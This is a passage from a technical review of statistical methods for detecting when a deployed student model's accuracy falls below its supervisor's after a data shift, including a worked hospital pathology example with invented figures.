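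This looks like the best test for a reversal when some labels can be obtained, because it measures the right quantity and doesn't depend on a line. However, the pairs were ordinary updates, not weakly supervised students. A "safe" result also means only that any loss is smaller than the tolerance, so a student slightly below its supervisor can pass.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, stretch a few labels further by adding another model's guesses. In its simplest form, their estimate is

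**error judged by guesses on unlabeled data + average correction on labelled data**

The correction is the error measured with correct labels minus the error measured with guesses. It removes the guesses' bias on average, even if the guesses are poor. Better guesses lead to earlier alarms. In one test, each step added one labelled and 15 unlabeled pictures, and the noise in the pictures slowly increased. The true error crossed the limit at step 600. This method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a method using only the labels raised one at about step 800. The gain is modest, and most of the experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is more than many users would accept.

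### Sequential tests without labels

Amoukou and colleagues make up for the missing labels with a second model that predicts the size of the first model's errors. They use labelled old data to choose a cutoff for the predicted error, so that most examples above it have large actual errors. After deployment, they track the share of examples above the cutoff and raise an alarm when it has clearly risen.

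The false-alarm guarantee depends on the assumption that wrongly flagged examples don't become more common after the shift. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this assumption in realistic settings. In artificial shifts on four datasets, the method detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false, even though the second model predicted errors rather poorly. In the census test, it detected 48% of the harmful shifts, but 2% of its alarms were false. Those alarms came, on average, about 430 examples after the shift began.

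One could adapt this to reversals by training the second model to predict whether the student or its supervisor is right when they disagree. That would probably fail when the student makes a new kind of mistake, because nothing in the old data resembles it.

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) develops a label-free alarm, also with a false-alarm guarantee, for models that adjust themselves during use. Zhang and colleagues ran this alarm too in the test with noisy pictures, and it never went off. They argue that label-free guarantees rely on hard-to-check assumptions about the models, and that such methods usually need a lot of data.

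### Tests based on disagreement

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) tests how much the training data determine a model's answers on new data. Its method, Detectron, trains more classifiers to fit the original training data while disagreeing with the deployed model as often as possible on a new sample. The training objective gives less weight to disagreeing on the whole new sample than to getting one more training example right, so the classifiers should disagree only where the training data allow it. Detectron reports a harmful shift if they disagree more on the new sample than on 95% of equally large samples of the old data.

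With ten examples, Detectron detected the change of hospital in Camelyon17 in 97% of trials and the change from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 in 37%. With 50 examples, the figures were 96% and 83%. The method assumes that the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same. It also needs the training data, a sample size fixed in advance and a new round of training for each sample. All the shifts in these tests were harmful, so the results don't show whether Detectron ignores harmless ones.

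*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) tested that with a successor called D3M, which needs no training data after deployment and no retraining. The model's last layer gives a range of plausible answers, and D3M measures how much answers sampled from this range can differ from the model's usual ones. One model, trained on records up to 2018 to predict which hospital patients would die within 14 days, stayed about as accurate afterwards, and D3M raised few alarms. Another, trained on adults aged 18 to 52, did worse on other age groups, and D3M detected the drop.

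D3M's results on small samples varied widely between runs. On heart-disease data from different hospitals, it detected the shift in 69% of trials with 50 examples, with a standard deviation of 33 points between runs. The comparison with Detectron also slightly favors D3M, because D3M was allowed a 10% false-alarm rate, while the Detectron figures, published by Ginsberg and colleagues, are for 5%.

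Neither test compares two models. An alarm for the student shows that its answers have become less reliable, but the supervisor's answers may have worsened more.

### Windows, gradual drift and subgroups

A longer window makes the prediction more precise but delays it. Suppose the student and supervisor disagree on 20% of the new examples and each agrees with a reference model on about 70%. Sampling error in the new data alone then gives the predicted lead a standard error of about 2.8 points with 1,000 examples and 1.4 points with 4,000. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected detection delay is shorter when a model's loss rises more, so small reversals take the longest to detect.

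When the data drift gradually, the alarm should compare each window with the original data. If it compares each window only with the previous one, it may never warn about a student that loses half a point a month. Averaging the student's lead over all examples since deployment delays the warning. If the student leads by four points for 10,000 examples and then trails by six, its average lead stays positive for about another 6,700 examples.

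Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a way round this: start a new sequential test at every step and raise an alarm when any of the tests triggers. A false alarm will then happen eventually, but if each test has at most a 1% chance of raising one, the average time to the first is guaranteed to be at least 100 steps.

An overall average can also hide a reversal in one hospital or patient group. In Li's experiments, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline confined to one topic, while separate monitors for each topic could detect it with the same budget. But testing 20 groups raises the chance of a false alarm, just as looking at the data 20 times does. To keep the total false-alarm rate at 5%, each group's test can have a rate of only 0.25%. Detecting the same lead 80% of the time then takes about 2.2 times as many examples per group, and each group has only a fraction of the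 data. So it makes sense to test only a few groups, chosen in advance because a reversal there would be likely or especially harmful.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A network of hospitals uses a student model to decide whether tissue slides show a tumour, and a new hospital joins. The network has 5,000 labelled slides from the old hospitals, 4,000 unlabelled slides from the new one, and six outside reference models. It plans to run the test only once, so it needs no correction for repeated tests.

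The agreement line for the reference models has a slope of 0.85. The table shows the average agreement with the six references:

| | Student | Supervisor | Difference in probits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on old slides | 92% | 88% | +0.230 |
| Agreement with references on old slides | 86% | 84.5% | +0.065 |
| Agreement with references on new slides | 76% | 79% | −0.100 |

The predicted lead is 0.85 × 0.230 + 2 × (−0.100 − 0.85 × 0.065) = −0.115 probits. Near 80% accuracy, that puts the student about 3.2 percentage points behind, with a bootstrap standard error of 2 points.

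The checks found no serious problems. The reference pairs lie close to their line, five of the six references predict a deficit when used alone, and the new hospital defines tumours the same way as the others.

In the backtest on 12 earlier changes of hospital, the predictions were typically wrong by 3 points, so the network uses that figure instead of 2. The student's true lead in those 12 cases averaged +3 points, with a standard deviation of 2.5. This gives *k* = 6.25 ÷ (6.25 + 9) = 0.41, and

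**updated lead = 3 + 0.41 × (−3.2 − 3) = +0.5 points**

**chance of reversal = Φ(−0.46 ÷ 1.92) = 41%**

With the costs given earlier, the thresholds are 5% and 90%, so the result is "cannot tell". (If nobody could label the slides, 41% would be above the single threshold of 33%, and the network should go back to the supervisor.)

The student and supervisor disagree on 600 of the 4,000 new slides. Pathologists label a random 150 of these without knowing which model gave which answer. The supervisor is right on 93 and the student on 57. The wealth in the betting test reaches about 69, well above 20. The student's estimated lead is 0.15 × (57 − 93)/150, or −3.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −5.9 to −1.3, and the result is now "behind".

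Before going back to the supervisor, the network needs to check that the supervisor is at least 80% accurate on the new hospital's slides. The pathologists also label 50 slides on which the two models agree, and the shared answer is right on 45. The supervisor's accuracy is then about 0.85 × 90% + 0.15 × 62% = 86%, and the student's is 82%. The network therefore gives the new hospital's slides to the supervisor and keeps the student everywhere else. With only 50 labels, the 86% estimate could be off by about seven points, so the pathologists should go on labelling.

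### Choosing a response

When a warning is uncertain, the natural first response is to gather labels, provided a reliable labeller is available and the delay is acceptable. If wrong answers could do serious harm in the meantime, it may be better to hand cases back at once and label afterwards.

Handing cases back to the supervisor is quick, but it helps only if the supervisor's own accuracy hasn't dropped too far. On the photographs with glass blur, Jeon and colleagues' supervisor was more accurate than the student, but neither model was fit for use. A human supervisor may also have too little time to take back every case. Cases from the hospital or group where the student has most clearly fallen below the supervisor should then go back first.

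Another option is to choose individual cases to send to the supervisor. Gorbett and Jana sent a question to a second language model only when the first model's answer had high perplexity under the second model. On MMLU, this recovered 80% of the accuracy gap between the two models, averaged across different shares of questions sent. Using the first model's own uncertainty recovered 55%, and by their formula, choosing questions at random would recover 50%. The second model was the more accurate one, so using this approach for a student that has fallen behind requires evidence that the supervisor is better on the cases it would receive.

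Reweighting supervisors with RAVEN suits users who have at least three supervisors and nobody to provide correct labels. It requires some training on the new data and works best when the supervisors make different mistakes.

Retraining on correct labels is the most expensive response and makes sense when the change in the data is permanent. It can also improve accuracy far more than going back. In the glass-blur experiment, correct labels would have made the student about four times as accurate. A retrained student needs a new set of agreements, a new backtest and a share of the error allowance. If a team expects to replace the student five times and wants at most a 5% chance of any false result, it can allow each test a 1% chance.
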